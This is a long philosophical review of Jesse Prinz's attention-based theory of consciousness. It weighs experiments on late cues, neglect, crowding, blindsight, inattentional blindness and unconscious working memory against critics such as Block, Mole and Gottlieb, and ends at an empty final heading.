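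In *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025) looked instead at how well people can judge their own answers. An earlier study by Annelinde Vandenbroucke and colleagues found that people judged their answers about equally well whether they relied on sensory memory or working memory, which suggested that both were conscious. But its cue pointed to only one item, so the results might not apply to the rest of the display.

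Comay and colleagues therefore avoided pointing to a location. They showed 101 participants a ring of letters for a quarter of a second, then named one letter and asked where it had been. The question came either a quarter of a second or eight seconds after the letters vanished. Participants also rated their confidence. The computer added a letter after each correct answer and removed one after each mistake, which kept accuracy at about 50% after both delays.

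With the shorter delay, people could handle more letters, but their confidence predicted their accuracy less well. In one analysis, the difference in how well it did so was about 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People were also less confident overall with the shorter delay, so the experiment did not support the idea that people overestimate how much they see in a brief display.

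Comay and colleagues take the poorer judgements as evidence against detailed experience. But judging an answer is a further use of information, so someone might experience a letter clearly for a moment yet be unsure where it was when she has to respond. Prinz can also explain the result. After eight seconds, participants must rely on letters encoded in working memory, and encoding may help them judge their answers. After a quarter of a second, they can also draw on letters that are available but not yet encoded. Since participants can still report letters after either delay, neither condition tests whether they experience letters that are unavailable.

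## Can there be experience without attention, or attention without experience?

Late-cue displays cannot show that people experience things their working memory *could not* encode, so researchers have looked for other cases of attention without experience or experience without attention. Whether or not the AIR theory is an access theory, it is false if a person can experience something that is unavailable to her working memory, or can fail to experience an intermediate-level representation that is available to it.

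The experiments are hard to apply to Prinz's theory because they may show that a subject was busy with something else without showing that what she ignored was unavailable to working memory.

Kaldas (2019), in *Is Attention Both Necessary and Sufficient for Consciousness?*, concludes that attention without consciousness is relatively easy to establish and consciousness without attention much harder. According to Chalmers, consciousness without attention is harder to establish because people use attention both to introspect and to report, so a person who describes her present experience is already attending to it. If she describes a past experience, she can include only what she remembers, and she may not remember what she didn't attend to.

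### The face that G.K. denies seeing

G.K. has a syndrome called visuo-spatial extinction. He can identify an object on either side if it appears alone. Geraint Rees recorded a strong brain response to a face on G.K.'s left that G.K. denied seeing. The response was in the fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe.

The fusiform face area is normally active when someone sees a face. If an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other, people see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. The area becomes more active whenever they see the face, although the pictures stay the same. But nobody thinks that a fusiform face area kept alive in a bottle would experience faces, so its activity alone is not sufficient for experience.

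Block suggests that if G.K.'s brain activity turned out to be recurrent, it would be evidence of an experience he could not know about in those circumstances. Rees disagrees. In a commentary with Claire Sergent, he argues that experience is subjective by definition, so any theory on which a brain scan can override the patient's report is mistaken. Another commentator, David Rosenthal, points out that Block thinks people are always in some way aware of their experiences, and asks why G.K. cannot report this one. Block answers that being aware of an experience is different from broadcasting its content. G.K. could be aware of the face in the sense that it is part of the same visual field as the object on the right, even though his brain does not broadcast it. This reply makes such an experience conceivable but gives no reason to think that G.K. had it.

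Prinz's view that G.K. did not experience the face, because he could not attend to it, explains the scans just as well.

Other patients with extinction are a bigger problem for Prinz. As Block notes, they can often compare an object on the left, which they say they cannot see, with one on the right. If the left object's representation was available to working memory, then by Prinz's definition they attended to the object and should have experienced it. Prinz would have to reply that the visual system compares the objects and makes only the result available to working memory.

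Some evidence suggests that the visual system can combine the two sides in this way. Block (2013), in *The Grain of Vision and the Grain of Attention*, describes a patient with neglect, a related condition in which people often fail to notice one side of space. Tony Ro showed him horizontal lines with arrow-like brackets at each end and asked him to mark the middle. The patient mostly failed to report the brackets on the left, but they shifted his mark just as they shift other people's.

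Chalmers doubts that neglect shows much about attention. He finds it unclear whether these patients lack the experience, and whether they have lost only attention, since the injury may make information less accessible in general. The second doubt does little to weaken Prinz's position, because he thinks that losing attention and losing this kind of accessibility are the same thing.

### Faces and scenes during a demanding task

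In dual-task experiments, people do a difficult task at the centre of their gaze while a picture appears to one side. They can often say whether the picture contained a face, or what kind of scene it showed. Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya concluded that people can be conscious of such things in the near absence of attention, and Block uses their work against Prinz.

De Brigard and Prinz reply that a near absence of attention still leaves some attention. Faces tend to attract attention, and a little attention may be spread over the whole display. They suggest that when people pay less attention to a picture, less of its detail can reach working memory, so they see only the gist. Some evidence that Block cites fits this suggestion. George Alvarez and Aude Oliva found signs that people register where a group of objects is centred better than the objects' shapes when they pay little or no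 attention.

Prinz's definition makes this reply almost too easy, because whatever people report was available to working memory, and so by definition they attended to it. As with the late-cue displays, no such report could be a counterexample. De Brigard and Prinz also argue that people would have missed the faces if they had paid them no attention, as happens in inattentional blindness. But Koch and Tsuchiya are questioning whether people generally miss what they don't attend to.

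A better argument is that people can miss even the gist of a scene if their main task is demanding enough, as Michael Cohen and colleagues found in 2011. This suggests that people in the earlier experiments had some attention to spare.

Mika Koivisto and Antti Revonsuo tried to separate attention from awareness by recording electrical activity at the scalp. One signal, which peaks about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, differs between stimuli people see and stimuli they do not. Another appears when people select one stimulus over others. Koivisto and Revonsuo found that the awareness signal began earlier and did not at first depend on which stimulus the task required people to select.

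De Brigard and Prinz offer two explanations. The early signal might show only that a stimulus is detectable, and the person would still need attention to detect it. Or the later signal might measure the selection of one stimulus from several that are all receiving some attention. The second explanation fits Prinz's distinction between making information available and encoding it. But if the later signal does not measure attention in his sense, he needs to say which signal does.

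### Lines too close together to attend to

Block thinks crowded displays are a better case, because people can't attend to an individual object in them however hard they try. He compares the grain of vision, roughly the finest detail a person can see, with the grain of attention, the closest spacing at which she can still pick out one item from its neighbours.

Patrick Cavanagh and colleagues measured the grain of attention by asking people to look steadily at a cross while moving their attention along a row of lines beside it. One line briefly changed colour to show where to start. The experimenter then told them to move their attention left or right, one line at a time. After five to seven moves, a line changed colour again, and they had to say whether it was the one they had reached.

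People could not do this reliably when the lines were close together, even when they could still see that the lines were separate. Block reports that at the centre of gaze the grain of attention is three times coarser than the grain of vision, and that 15 degrees away it is 20 times coarser.

Letters that are too close together are usually hard to identify, an effect called crowding. If you look at a cross to the left of the letters XTX, you may be unable to tell that the middle one is a T. The visual system detects the letters' features but mixes up which feature belongs to which letter. If all three letters are T's, their features are the same, so mixing them up makes no difference, and people can usually name the middle one. Block calls this identity-crowding.

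Yury Petrov and Ariella Popple found a similar effect with groups of three tilted patterns. People identified the whole group correctly 96% of the time when all three leaned right, but only 53% when the middle one leaned left.

Block argues that a person must be seeing the middle T if she can consciously detect it, distinguish it from the background and from other shapes, and identify it. The T is too close to its neighbours for her to attend to it individually, so she experiences an object without attending to it. He allows that she may be attending diffusely to the area around it.

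Cavanagh thinks people see only a texture when objects are this close together, and that they can attend to the texture. Block replies with an experiment by Jeremy Freeman and Denis Pelli, who showed people a set of letters and later cued the position of one. People retained about six letters whether the letters were crowded or widely spaced. With unfamiliar Armenian letters, they retained only a little over two. This suggests that the visual system was registering individual letters, but Block accepts that it may have done so unconsciously until the cue. In a reply to Michael Tye, Block says the most controversial step in his argument is the claim that a conscious percept can single out an item even if the singling out is partly unconscious.

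Block notes in *Seeing and Windows of Integration* (2013) that his critics Henry Taylor and Bradley Richards accept that people do not attend to the crowded object itself. Taylor and Richards doubt that people consciously see it.

Taylor and Sayim (2020), in *Redundancy masking and the identity crowding debate*, argue that people may seem to see the middle letter because they already know it is there. When Sayim and Taylor told participants that there were three letters and asked for the middle one, participants named the T in TTT correctly 94% of the time. In another experiment, they didn't tell participants this and asked a different group to describe and draw whatever they saw. An eye-tracker removed the letters if participants tried to look straight at them. Only 44% of the responses to TTT were correct, and all the incorrect ones reported two T's instead of three.

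The two percentages measure different things, because someone who sees only two T's can still answer "T" when asked for the middle letter but will draw the wrong number of letters. When Sayim and Taylor gave people a printed picture of two T's and asked for the middle letter, most answered "T", although they could see that there was no middle letter. So the 94% score is poor evidence that people saw three letters, and the 44% leaves open whether some of them did. Taylor and Sayim suggest that even the participants who drew three T's may have inferred the third from the look of the whole group.

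Even if Block is right about what people see, Prinz can reply that he never says a person must single out each thing she experiences. If diffuse attention to the area makes the middle T available to working memory, his condition is met. Adrienne Prettyman similarly argues that people see the middle letter as part of a larger object, which they attend to.

The closely spaced lines are harder for Prinz to explain than the letters. A viewer can't keep track of one line in the middle of the row, so her working memory may be able to encode the row but not that line. If she still experiences each line individually, she may be experiencing something unavailable to working memory. Prinz would have to say that she experiences a striped row but not each line as a separate object. The measurements of attention and visual acuity don't show which description is right.

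### Attention to things people cannot see

There is more experimental evidence for attention without experience. Robert Kentridge and colleagues tested G.Y., a man with blindsight, by asking him whether a target had appeared in the blind part of his visual field. When a cue appeared there just before the target and correctly indicated its location, G.Y. answered faster and made fewer mistakes. Kentridge and colleagues concluded that he was attending to something he did not experience.

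Kentridge, Tanja Nijboer and Charles Heywood then looked for the same effect in people with normal vision. They briefly showed participants a coloured disk, followed by a ring that prevented them from seeing the disk. Participants responded to the ring faster when it matched the unseen disk's colour, but only if an arrow had directed their attention to the disk's location beforehand.

Yi Jiang and colleagues used pictures that themselves attracted attention. They showed one eye a nude and a scrambled picture, and showed the other eye bright scrambled patterns that kept participants from seeing the nude. The nude still affected how well participants detected a target that then appeared in the same place. This effect depended on the nude's sex and the participant's sex and sexual orientation.

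De Brigard and Prinz answer that attending to a place is different from modulating the representation of an object. They claim only that an object's representation becomes conscious when attention modulates it. The cue may have made G.Y. attend to a region, but his brain injury prevents him from forming a good representation of what is there. Attending to the region could still help him by making the cells that respond to it more sensitive, devoting more cells to it, or preparing him to respond to something there.

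They say the same about the disks. The arrow appeared before the disk, so it could have directed attention only to the disk's location. On a common account of this kind of masking, the ring then draws attention away from the disk. They find Jiang's experiment more challenging, because the nude itself attracted attention. They argue that it attracted attention to its location, but that the patterns shown to the other eye prevented attention from modulating the nude's representation.

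Part of this defence has independent support. Many neuroscientists distinguish a dorsal pathway in the brain, which helps guide movement, from a ventral pathway, which helps identify objects. Fang Fang and Sheng He found that pictures hidden by this two-eye method increased activity in the dorsal pathway but not in the ventral one. We would expect this result if the hidden nude directed attention to a place without becoming an attended object.

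But location alone cannot explain the results. Jiang's participants responded differently to male and female nudes, so their brains must have processed more than the pictures' location. The arrow also increased the effect of the disk's *colour*. De Brigard and Prinz can say that the arrow made the colour-sensitive cells for that region more responsive, but it's hard to see how this differs from modulating the disk's representation. Since they define modulation by its role in getting information to working memory, we can't tell whether the arrow modulated the disk's representation until we know whether the disk became available to working memory. Synchronous firing could provide an independent test, but De Brigard and Prinz cite no measurements of it from these three experiments.

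Later work challenges the distinction more directly. Psychologists test for attention to objects by drawing a person's attention to one end of a shape. If she then responds faster to a target at the other end than to one equally far away on a different shape, her attention has spread through the object, and attention to a place would not explain this. Liam Norman, Heywood and Kentridge found that participants' attention spread this way through objects they could not see. *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* uses their result against Prinz, as evidence that attention is not sufficient for consciousness.

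Prinz could say that attention spread through the unseen objects without making them available to working memory. That would be consistent with the AIR theory, which predicts no experience without availability. But he would have to give up the claim that every kind of attention makes information available, which is his main argument for defining attention in terms of working memory. If the unseen objects were instead available at the intermediate level, he could keep the definition, but the theory would be false.

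### Can people be wrong about seeing nothing?

Both sides rely on what people say they see. In his commentary on Block, Prinz argues that Block cannot trust some of these reports and question others. When one eye is shown a face and the other a house, the picture a person doesn't see still activates early visual areas. Block denies that this activity is conscious, according to Prinz because people say they see only one picture. Prinz asks why a theorist who can overrule people who say they see nothing couldn't also say that early visual areas, or even the retina, have experiences.

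Prinz adds that we don't have to rely on other people, since anyone can take part in these experiments and notice what it is like to miss a stimulus.

Block agrees that research has to begin with reports, but he thinks that when a brain measurement conflicts with a report, scientists should look for the best explanation of all the evidence, which may require rejecting the report. People with Anton's syndrome, for instance, are blind but insist that they can see. Block compares experience with heat. Scientists first identified heat partly by how things felt, but they can now say that something is hot even if it feels cold to someone.

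This is a good answer to the worry about the retina. We can doubt some reports without doubting all of them equally. When the picture a person sees alternates while the images on her retinas stay the same, retinal activity does not explain the change. But the same reasoning doesn't establish that G.K. experienced the face. Block's case for that depends on his view that recurrent activity is enough for experience, and his argument from late-cue displays does not favour that view over Prinz's.

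Chalmers has another way to avoid attributing experiences to the retina. He trusts reports people make during an experience more than reports they make afterwards, especially later reports that they did *not* experience something. People can describe alternating pictures while they are looking at them. In inattentional blindness experiments, the experimenter usually asks about the unexpected object only after it has gone, when the person may have forgotten it. Trying the experiment yourself, as Prinz suggests, does not help, because you would also forget.

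Prinz also argues that unattended stimuli behave differently from the things people normally experience. For example, they don't produce apparent motion, the impression that one object is moving when two appear in turn at different places. Chalmers replies that such differences may result from a lack of attention rather than a lack of experience. He thinks the experiments clearly show only that even a surprising object can fail to attract attention.

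### How much do inattentive people see?

Prinz's other reason for believing people who say they saw nothing is that they guess at chance whether an object was present. If they do guess at chance, we have no sign that the object left any trace they could use. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related claim in five experiments with about 25,000 people.

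In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had not noticed anything unusual. The experimenters then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those 107 people, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

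| Experiment | Unexpected object | Share who said they noticed nothing | Features they reported better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 28.6% | Side |
| 2 | Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 27.7% | Colour |
| 3 | Red line, 0.2 seconds, with confidence ratings | 30.9% | Side |
| 4 | Moving black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57.3% | Colour and shape, but not side |
| 5 | Moving orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29.0% | Colour and shape, but not side |

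Some of the effects were small, but they conflict with the idea that people who miss an object retain no information about it.

Nartker and colleagues also tested whether people tend to say "no" when they are unsure. In three of the experiments, some participants were asked whether they had noticed anything although no extra object had appeared. Let *H* be the proportion of people who say "yes" when there is an object, and *F* the proportion who say "yes" when there is not. Signal detection theory uses these to separate a person's sensitivity, *d′*, from her bias, *c*:

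*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve. In the fifth experiment, *H* was 0.71 and *F* was 0.073, so *z*(*H*) is about 0.55 and *z*(*F*) about −1.45. *d′* is therefore about 2.0 and *c* about 0.45. A positive *c* means people lean towards "no", so some who said they noticed nothing may have seen something but been too unsure to say so.

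One of the paper's reviewers thought the results changed little. In the first experiment, 39 of the people who said they had noticed nothing chose the wrong side and 68 chose the right one. If about 39 of the 68 were lucky guessers, only 29 people had seen something. Counting them as having noticed the line reduces the rate of inattentional blindness from about 29% to 21%. Nartker and colleagues object that this calculation assumes each person either saw the line or did not. They think seeing comes in degrees, so someone can have some information about the line and still choose the wrong side. Because each person had only one surprise trial, the results show only how the group did, not which individuals saw something.

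The reviewer also questioned the third experiment, in which 204 people were highly confident that they had noticed nothing but, as a group, still did better than chance at saying which side the line was on. Eighteen of them were also highly confident about the side, and 14 were right. The reviewer suspected that the 18 had misunderstood the confidence scale. Nartker and colleagues reply that a person can be sure there was nothing there and also sure that, if there was something, it was on the left. They also found few signs of such misunderstanding among people who had noticed the line.

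These results do not prove that people experienced the objects. Another reviewer suggested that unconscious processing could have influenced the answers, as it seems to in blindsight. Nartker and colleagues accept this possibility and call their claim about awareness tentative. But they think people's deliberate answers about an object are some evidence that they consciously saw it.

The results weaken the evidence that experience disappears when attention does, but they do not refute Prinz's theory. If people dimly experienced the line, he can say they were still attending to it a little. The cross task may have reduced attention to the edge of the display without removing it.

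If people did not experience the line, Prinz has to explain how they could answer questions about it. They answered after judging the cross and saying whether they had noticed anything, so they must have kept some information about the line. Prinz's theory implies that they experienced the line if working memory had encoded an intermediate-level representation of it, so he would have to say that the information influenced their guesses in some other way.

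Researchers still disagree about what inattentional blindness is. Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, leaves open whether people fail to experience the unexpected object or fail to remember it. *Constructing Experience*, a short book on expectation and attention, holds that the evidence strongly favours the view that conscious perception requires attention, but suggests an exception when people seem to perceive an expected stimulus that never appears. This would not be an exception on Prinz's definition if the brain produced an intermediate-level representation of the expected stimulus and made it available to working memory, since a person can attend to an image of something that is not there.

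## Can working memory be specified without bringing in a conscious subject?

Prinz's replies to the attention experiments repeatedly appeal to working memory. If someone says she noticed nothing but can tell which side a red line was on, Prinz has to decide whether the line was available to her working memory, and that depends on what working memory is. Mole worries that the usual definition of working memory already assumes a conscious person.

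Prinz explains consciousness through attention and attention through working memory. Following Baddeley, he describes working memory as a short-term store that allows for "executive control". The phrase suggests an executive, someone who decides what to do with the stored information. Mole points out that consciousness belongs primarily to people and animals. We call a representation conscious only because a conscious person or animal has it. If the executive is that conscious person, Prinz is saying only that a content becomes conscious when it becomes available to a conscious person.

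### The burning house

To avoid circularity, Prinz has to define executive control without mentioning a conscious executive. He might say that a representation is under executive control if it combines with a creature's beliefs and desires to determine what the creature does.

Mole rejects this definition because of a patient with neglect whom Prinz discusses in his book. She looks at two pictures of a house, one with flames coming from a window on the left. She cannot see any difference between them, but when she has to choose, she consistently prefers the house without flames. Her brain must represent the flames, and the representation seems to work together with her beliefs and desires to guide her choice. The proposed definition would count this as executive control, although she does not experience the flames.

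Mole suggests that the case could be excluded because the flames influence which house the patient picks but do not enable her to do anything directed at the flames themselves. He adds that Prinz never develops an account like this.

A person who saw the flames could point at them, shout for help, or pick out the burning house for a leaflet on fire safety. The patient seems able to do only one thing with the information. We can describe this difference without saying who is conscious of what, so the definition need not be circular. But the availability of information for whatever task comes up is very nearly what Block means by access. If Prinz defined executive control this way, he would be granting his critics' claim that working memory is the global workspace or the gateway to it.

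### One brain system among several

Prinz responds by treating the definition as a rough guide to which system he means. He says that "working memory" refers to a specific psychological system that scientists have studied extensively, so it should not be a name for just any short-term store. Mole compares this system to a natural kind. A different store that informed deliberate choices would not be working memory, just as a different clear liquid would not be water.

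Prinz thinks the nature of working memory is partly neural and partly functional, and that it would be "foolish" to ask which is its true essence. If he can identify working memory by its place in the brain, he doesn't need to say what is special about executive control, or who the executive is.

Mole shows how Prinz uses this idea against an experiment that David Soto, Teemu Mäntylä and Juha Silvanto published in 2011. As Persuh, LaRock and Berger (2018) describe it in *Working Memory and Consciousness*, the experimenters briefly showed participants a tilted striped patch, then a mask that made the patch hard to see, and asked them to keep the patch in mind. Several seconds later another patch appeared, and participants judged how it was tilted relative to the first. They also rated how well they had seen the first patch, from 1 (not at all) to 4. Even on trials they rated 1, their tilt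 judgments were right more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

If working memory encoded patches that participants did not experience, that is a problem for the AIR theory. Prinz replies that the patches were in fragile visual short-term memory, the store that Sligte and colleagues proposed to explain their late-cue results. In 2011 Sligte's group reported that magnetic stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex affected this store and working memory differently, which suggests they are separate. According to Mole, Prinz does not deny that the participants made deliberate judgements under executive control, or that the unseen patches influenced those judgements. So for Prinz, a store can inform deliberate judgements without being the one that matters for consciousness.

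His evidence that the patches were in the fragile store is weak. Persuh and colleagues report that he relies partly on timing. Participants did no worse after five seconds, whereas visual working memory seems to decay after about four. But fragile memory also fades over a few seconds, so this result does not favour it. Participants also did better than chance when a distractor appeared during the delay, even though new images can disrupt fragile memory, as the irrelevant rectangles did in Sligte's experiments. Some researchers doubt that the fragile store exists at all.

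Even if Prinz is right about the store, he has not explained why participants failed to experience the patches. His theory requires only *availability* to working memory, and he counts the items in late-cue experiments as conscious because a cue can bring them into working memory. He therefore has to add that the striped patches were in the fragile store but working memory could not encode them. This is hard to believe, because participants were trying to remember the patches and used them a few seconds later. He could say, as he might about patients with extinction, that the visual system compares the two patches and makes only the result available.

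On Mole's ambitious reading of the intermediate-level condition, Prinz could say that the participants' brains kept only a low-level record of the tilt. This is plausible for stripes, because the earliest visual areas register orientation. On Mole's modest reading, Prinz cannot give this answer, because a low-level record that was available would be conscious too.

The low-level reply would not cover every experiment. Persuh and colleagues describe a study in which Pan and colleagues asked people to remember a face that a mask had kept them from seeing. When the experimenters hid a second face from awareness and gradually made it clearer, people detected it sooner if it matched the first. A face is not an isolated feature, but Prinz could still say that the first face had merely primed people's vision, because they did not have to do anything with the remembered face.

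Prinz may not need any of these replies if the participants in Soto's experiment did see the patches. Timo Stein and colleagues argue that people who rate a patch 1 may have seen it faintly but been too cautious to say so. Participants reported seeing something on about half the trials, so on many of the others, what they saw may have been only slightly too faint for them to report. On this explanation, a faint experience guided their answers, as we would expect on Prinz's theory.

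### Later studies of unseen targets

Trübutschek and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, recorded the brain's magnetic fields to test whether people can remember things they have not seen. They flashed a grey square in one of 20 positions, masked it, and asked people a few seconds later where it had been. Beninger (2019), in *A Philosophical Examination of Working Memory*, reports that when people said they had seen nothing, they still chose the right position on 22% of trials, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. They did equally well when an irrelevant square appeared during the delay.

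Participants might have experienced the square faintly, or they might have guessed its position at once and then consciously remembered their guess. In either case, Trübutschek and colleagues expected the brain activity to resemble what they recorded when participants saw the square. On trials where participants saw it, a rhythm over the frontal cortex stayed weak throughout the delay, and the researchers could use a computer to work out the square's position from signals at the back of the head. They found neither sign when participants answered correctly without having seen the square. They suggest that the connections between neurons had changed briefly, storing the position while the neurons were quiet.

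Persuh and colleagues are not convinced, because a masked target can alter how the mask looks. A participant who never saw the square might still notice that the mask was slightly brighter in one place, and answer using this conscious clue to the square's position.

Trübutschek's group later asked participants to report where the unseen square would be after a turn of 120 degrees, rather than where it had been. Participants still did better than chance, although not as well as before. If they could manipulate the unseen position in this way, it would be hard to deny that working memory held it. But Beninger notes that the unseen square may have prompted a conscious guess at the end, which participants then rotated. Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019), in *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, found that people could also retain the positions of two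 unseen squares and the order in which they had appeared.

In *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized*, Pedale, Fontan and colleagues (2023) told participants which of two shapes to remember. Participants' brains retained only the relevant shape during the delay when the shapes were visible, but retained both when the shapes were hidden from awareness. Participants could still use the relevant hidden shape to do better than chance, but only if they had consciously seen the cue identifying it.

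Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson (2025), in *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, then tested whether people could redirect attention to an unseen target. A cue showed 27 participants which shape was the target and which side of the screen it would probably be on, but the side was wrong on roughly a fifth of the trials. Participants had to remember whether the target was at the top, middle or bottom. On most trials, flashing patterns shown to one eye hid the shapes shown to the other. The table gives participants' sensitivity, *d′*, where 0 means guessing.

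| Target | Cue gave the correct side | Cue gave the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 3.19 | 2.32 |
| Unseen | 0.15 | −0.07 |

Participants remembered unseen targets slightly better than chance when the targets appeared on the expected side, but not on the other side. In both cases, the lateral prefrontal cortex was more active than on trials with no target. Pedale and colleagues suggest that this activity may be an attempt at working memory that fails when attention has to move. The evidence is tentative, since the prefrontal results would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons.

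If unseen targets cannot redirect attention as visible ones can, they may not be in the same memory system, which would help Prinz. But Beninger reports that Prinz locates working memory mainly in the frontal lobes, including the lateral prefrontal cortex. If unseen targets activate this area, Prinz cannot easily use location to argue that they are in a separate system. He could point out that they are harder to use, but he would then be identifying working memory by its role.

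Beninger does not think there is enough evidence for working memory that is wholly cut off from consciousness. This defence of Prinz depends entirely on what a working memory store does. Beninger requires it to maintain information, make it available for manipulation, have a limited capacity and resist distraction. Experiments with unseen targets have shown that people can maintain information despite distraction, but have not clearly shown that they can manipulate it or that the store has the usual capacity limit.

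### Is there one system to find?

Prinz's solution also assumes that neuroscientists will find a single system. Postle (2005) argues that no specialised system is responsible for working memory. In his view, attention recruits brain systems that evolved for perceiving, representing and acting, and working memory results from their coordination.

If Postle is right, Prinz's definitions contain a second circle. Prinz explains attention as what makes information available to working memory, while Postle explains working memory partly through attention. This circle is less worrying than Mole's, because Prinz can try to describe attention independently of working memory, as synchronised firing in the sensory areas. He would still have to say which processes those signals must be able to reach, and Postle does not think a single specialised system carries out those processes.

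Beninger agrees that working memory has no single mechanism. He identifies it by four functional properties, and thinks that neurons may sustain it by continuing to fire or by silent changes in their connections. In one experiment he cites, Jarrod Lewis-Peacock and colleagues found that brain activity representing an item fell to its normal level when participants did not need the item, and returned when the item became relevant again.

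Beninger thinks people do not experience such items while they are silent. As further evidence, he cites an experiment by Saul Sternberg, who asked people whether a digit had been in a list of up to six that they had just seen. Each extra digit slowed their answers by about the same amount. Sternberg concluded that people search the remembered digits one at a time, and Beninger infers that people are not conscious of all the digits at once. If working memory can hold digits that nobody is experiencing, this seems to contradict Prinz, because anything working memory has encoded must have been available to it.

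Much of this disagreement is about what "working memory" means. As Beninger points out, Prinz writes that working memory is "not a storehouse but a collection of 'executive' processes". In this sense, the silent digits are not in working memory. Information is available to working memory when the executive processes in the frontal lobes can use it immediately.

This removes the counterexample but brings back Mole's problem. If working memory is a collection of executive processes, Prinz cannot treat executive control as a rough description that helps the reader identify the system. He has to say which processes count as executive, either by what they do or by where they are in the brain.

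Evidence from brain damage makes it difficult to specify working memory by brain location alone. Beninger reports that people with extensive prefrontal damage can still remember a list of words or numbers normally, but do worse when they have to shift attention or ignore distractions. Prinz could reply that part of the system has survived in these patients. But to decide whether enough has survived, he would probably ask what the patients can still do.

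### The system or the job it does

Suppose neuroscientists do find one system in the frontal lobes that fits Prinz's description. A stroke damages this system in a patient, and a different part of her brain gradually takes over its function. She can again report what she sees, reason about it and act on it. Does she also experience what she sees?

If the particular system matters, a person whose working memory was replaced by a different system could have all the access that Block describes without having experiences. Prinz's theory would then have less in common with other access theories, but he would have to explain why availability to the original system produces experience when availability to its replacement does not. He could say that some identities, such as that of water and H₂O, have no further explanation. However, Lamme could say the same about recurrent processing, and his theory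 does not require any connection to the frontal lobes.

If working memory's job is what matters, the patient again counts as having experiences. Prinz can explain why the job matters, because he holds that consciousness exists to make information available for decisions about what to do. But then his theory is again open to the charge that it is an access theory, and to Mole's demand for an account of executive control. The choice between the job and the neurons also affects whether machines could have experiences, since they might do the same job without neurons.

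Prinz would probably resist the example. According to Mole, he doubts that very different brains or other physical systems could realise the same conscious states. He argues that actual creatures vary remarkably little in how they realise particular mental states, and that claims about other possible creatures risk assuming the answer. This is a fair warning about imaginary cases, but it leaves open whether the system's job contributes to experience in actual brains.

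Prinz's claim that working memory is both neural and functional by nature does not avoid the charge either. An access theory need not imply that access is enough for experience, or that any system providing access would do. If working memory's function includes making information usable for report and deliberation, his theory is still an access theory, but a narrower one that also requires the right neurons.

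Prinz could also adopt Mole's reading of the AIR theory as an account of how brains produce experience rather than of what experience is. He could then identify working memory by its anatomy without implying that access is part of experience. Block could accept such a theory as an account of what causes experience.

This would be a serious problem for Prinz. He presents the full theory at the end of a chapter called "What Is Consciousness?", where he looks for the level at which we should identify conscious states with brain states. He also acknowledges an explanatory gap between experience and any physical description. Mole concludes that hard problems remain before a theory like Prinz's can explain what conscious states are.

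### Does availability require awareness of one's own experience?

Gottlieb arrives at the conscious subject through a different argument. He claims that Prinz's theory, once spelled out, collapses into a *higher-order* theory, which is a different charge from saying that it collapses into an access theory.

On a higher-order theory, a state is conscious because the person is aware of being in it. David Rosenthal, who holds the best-known version, thinks this awareness is a thought. You consciously see an apple when your visual system represents the apple and you also have a thought that you are seeing it. You are normally unaware of this thought. A blindsight patient represents the X on the screen but has no suitable thought about seeing it, so there is nothing it is like for him to see it.

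First-order theorists deny that a person has to be aware of her own mental state for that state to be conscious. Fred Dretske, for example, held that an experience is conscious because it makes a person aware of the world, not because she is aware of the experience. Prinz also presents himself as a first-order theorist, since he denies that attention involves representing one's own representations.

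Gottlieb's target is any first-order theory that explains consciousness in mental terms that do not mention experience, such as availability to reasoning or to working memory. Applied to Prinz, his argument runs as follows:

1. A perceptual state is conscious because it is available to working memory.
2. Availability is a disposition, so something must underlie it.
3. What underlies it is that the person attends to the state.
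4. A person can attend to something only if she is aware of it in some way.
5. So a person is aware of each of her conscious states.

Line 5 is the claim that defines a higher-order theory. The awareness doesn't have to be conscious, so Gottlieb is not saying that people constantly examine their own experiences. Rosenthal takes the awareness to be a thought, but it doesn't have to be one. Attention itself could provide it.

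Gottlieb supports line 4 with Stoljar's view that attention is a secondary state. To attend to an apple, you must already stand in some other psychological relation to it, such as seeing it. Gottlieb thinks the same holds for attention to one's own states. He finds it peculiar that attending to a state should be enough to make it conscious while the person remains entirely unaware of it.

The argument depends on an ambiguity in "attends to the state". Gottlieb quotes Prinz as saying that a representation can "itself be an object of attention". In the next sentence, Prinz says more accurately that we attend to a stimulus by "attentionally modulating a representation of that stimulus". The person attends to the apple, and her brain does this by changing its representation of the apple. Similarly, your pupils widen in the dark and help you see the path without making you aware of them. If line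 3 means only that attention modulates the state, line 4 does not apply to it.

Gottlieb also has a more general argument that does not depend on attention. Suppose you see traffic and decide not to cross the road. He asks how your seeing the traffic could be available for this decision if you were unaware of seeing it. He admits that "available" does not always imply awareness, since a prescription can be available at the pharmacy without your knowing that it is ready. But he thinks a person's experiences must be available to her in a sense that involves awareness.

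Prinz can reply that the representation is available to a brain system, which can receive a signal from the visual areas whether or not the person knows anything about her visual states. To stay on the pavement, she needs to know that cars are coming, not that she is seeing them. The reply is stronger if Prinz identifies working memory by its neurons, because Gottlieb's argument is about theories stated in mental terms. Gottlieb notes that the neural property underlying availability might turn out to be awareness of the state, but this is only a possibility.

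Gottlieb also argues that a higher-order version would fit the rest of what Prinz says. It could allow that people have experiences they have not reported, and that they experience more than working memory has encoded. It would not have to make the prefrontal cortex essential, since some higher-order theorists do not. This shows that Prinz could adopt a higher-order theory, but not that he already holds one. Gottlieb mentions that, according to the philosopher Richard Brown, Prinz is sympathetic to the argument, so Prinz may mind the conclusion less than other first-order theorists would.

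### Who has the experience?

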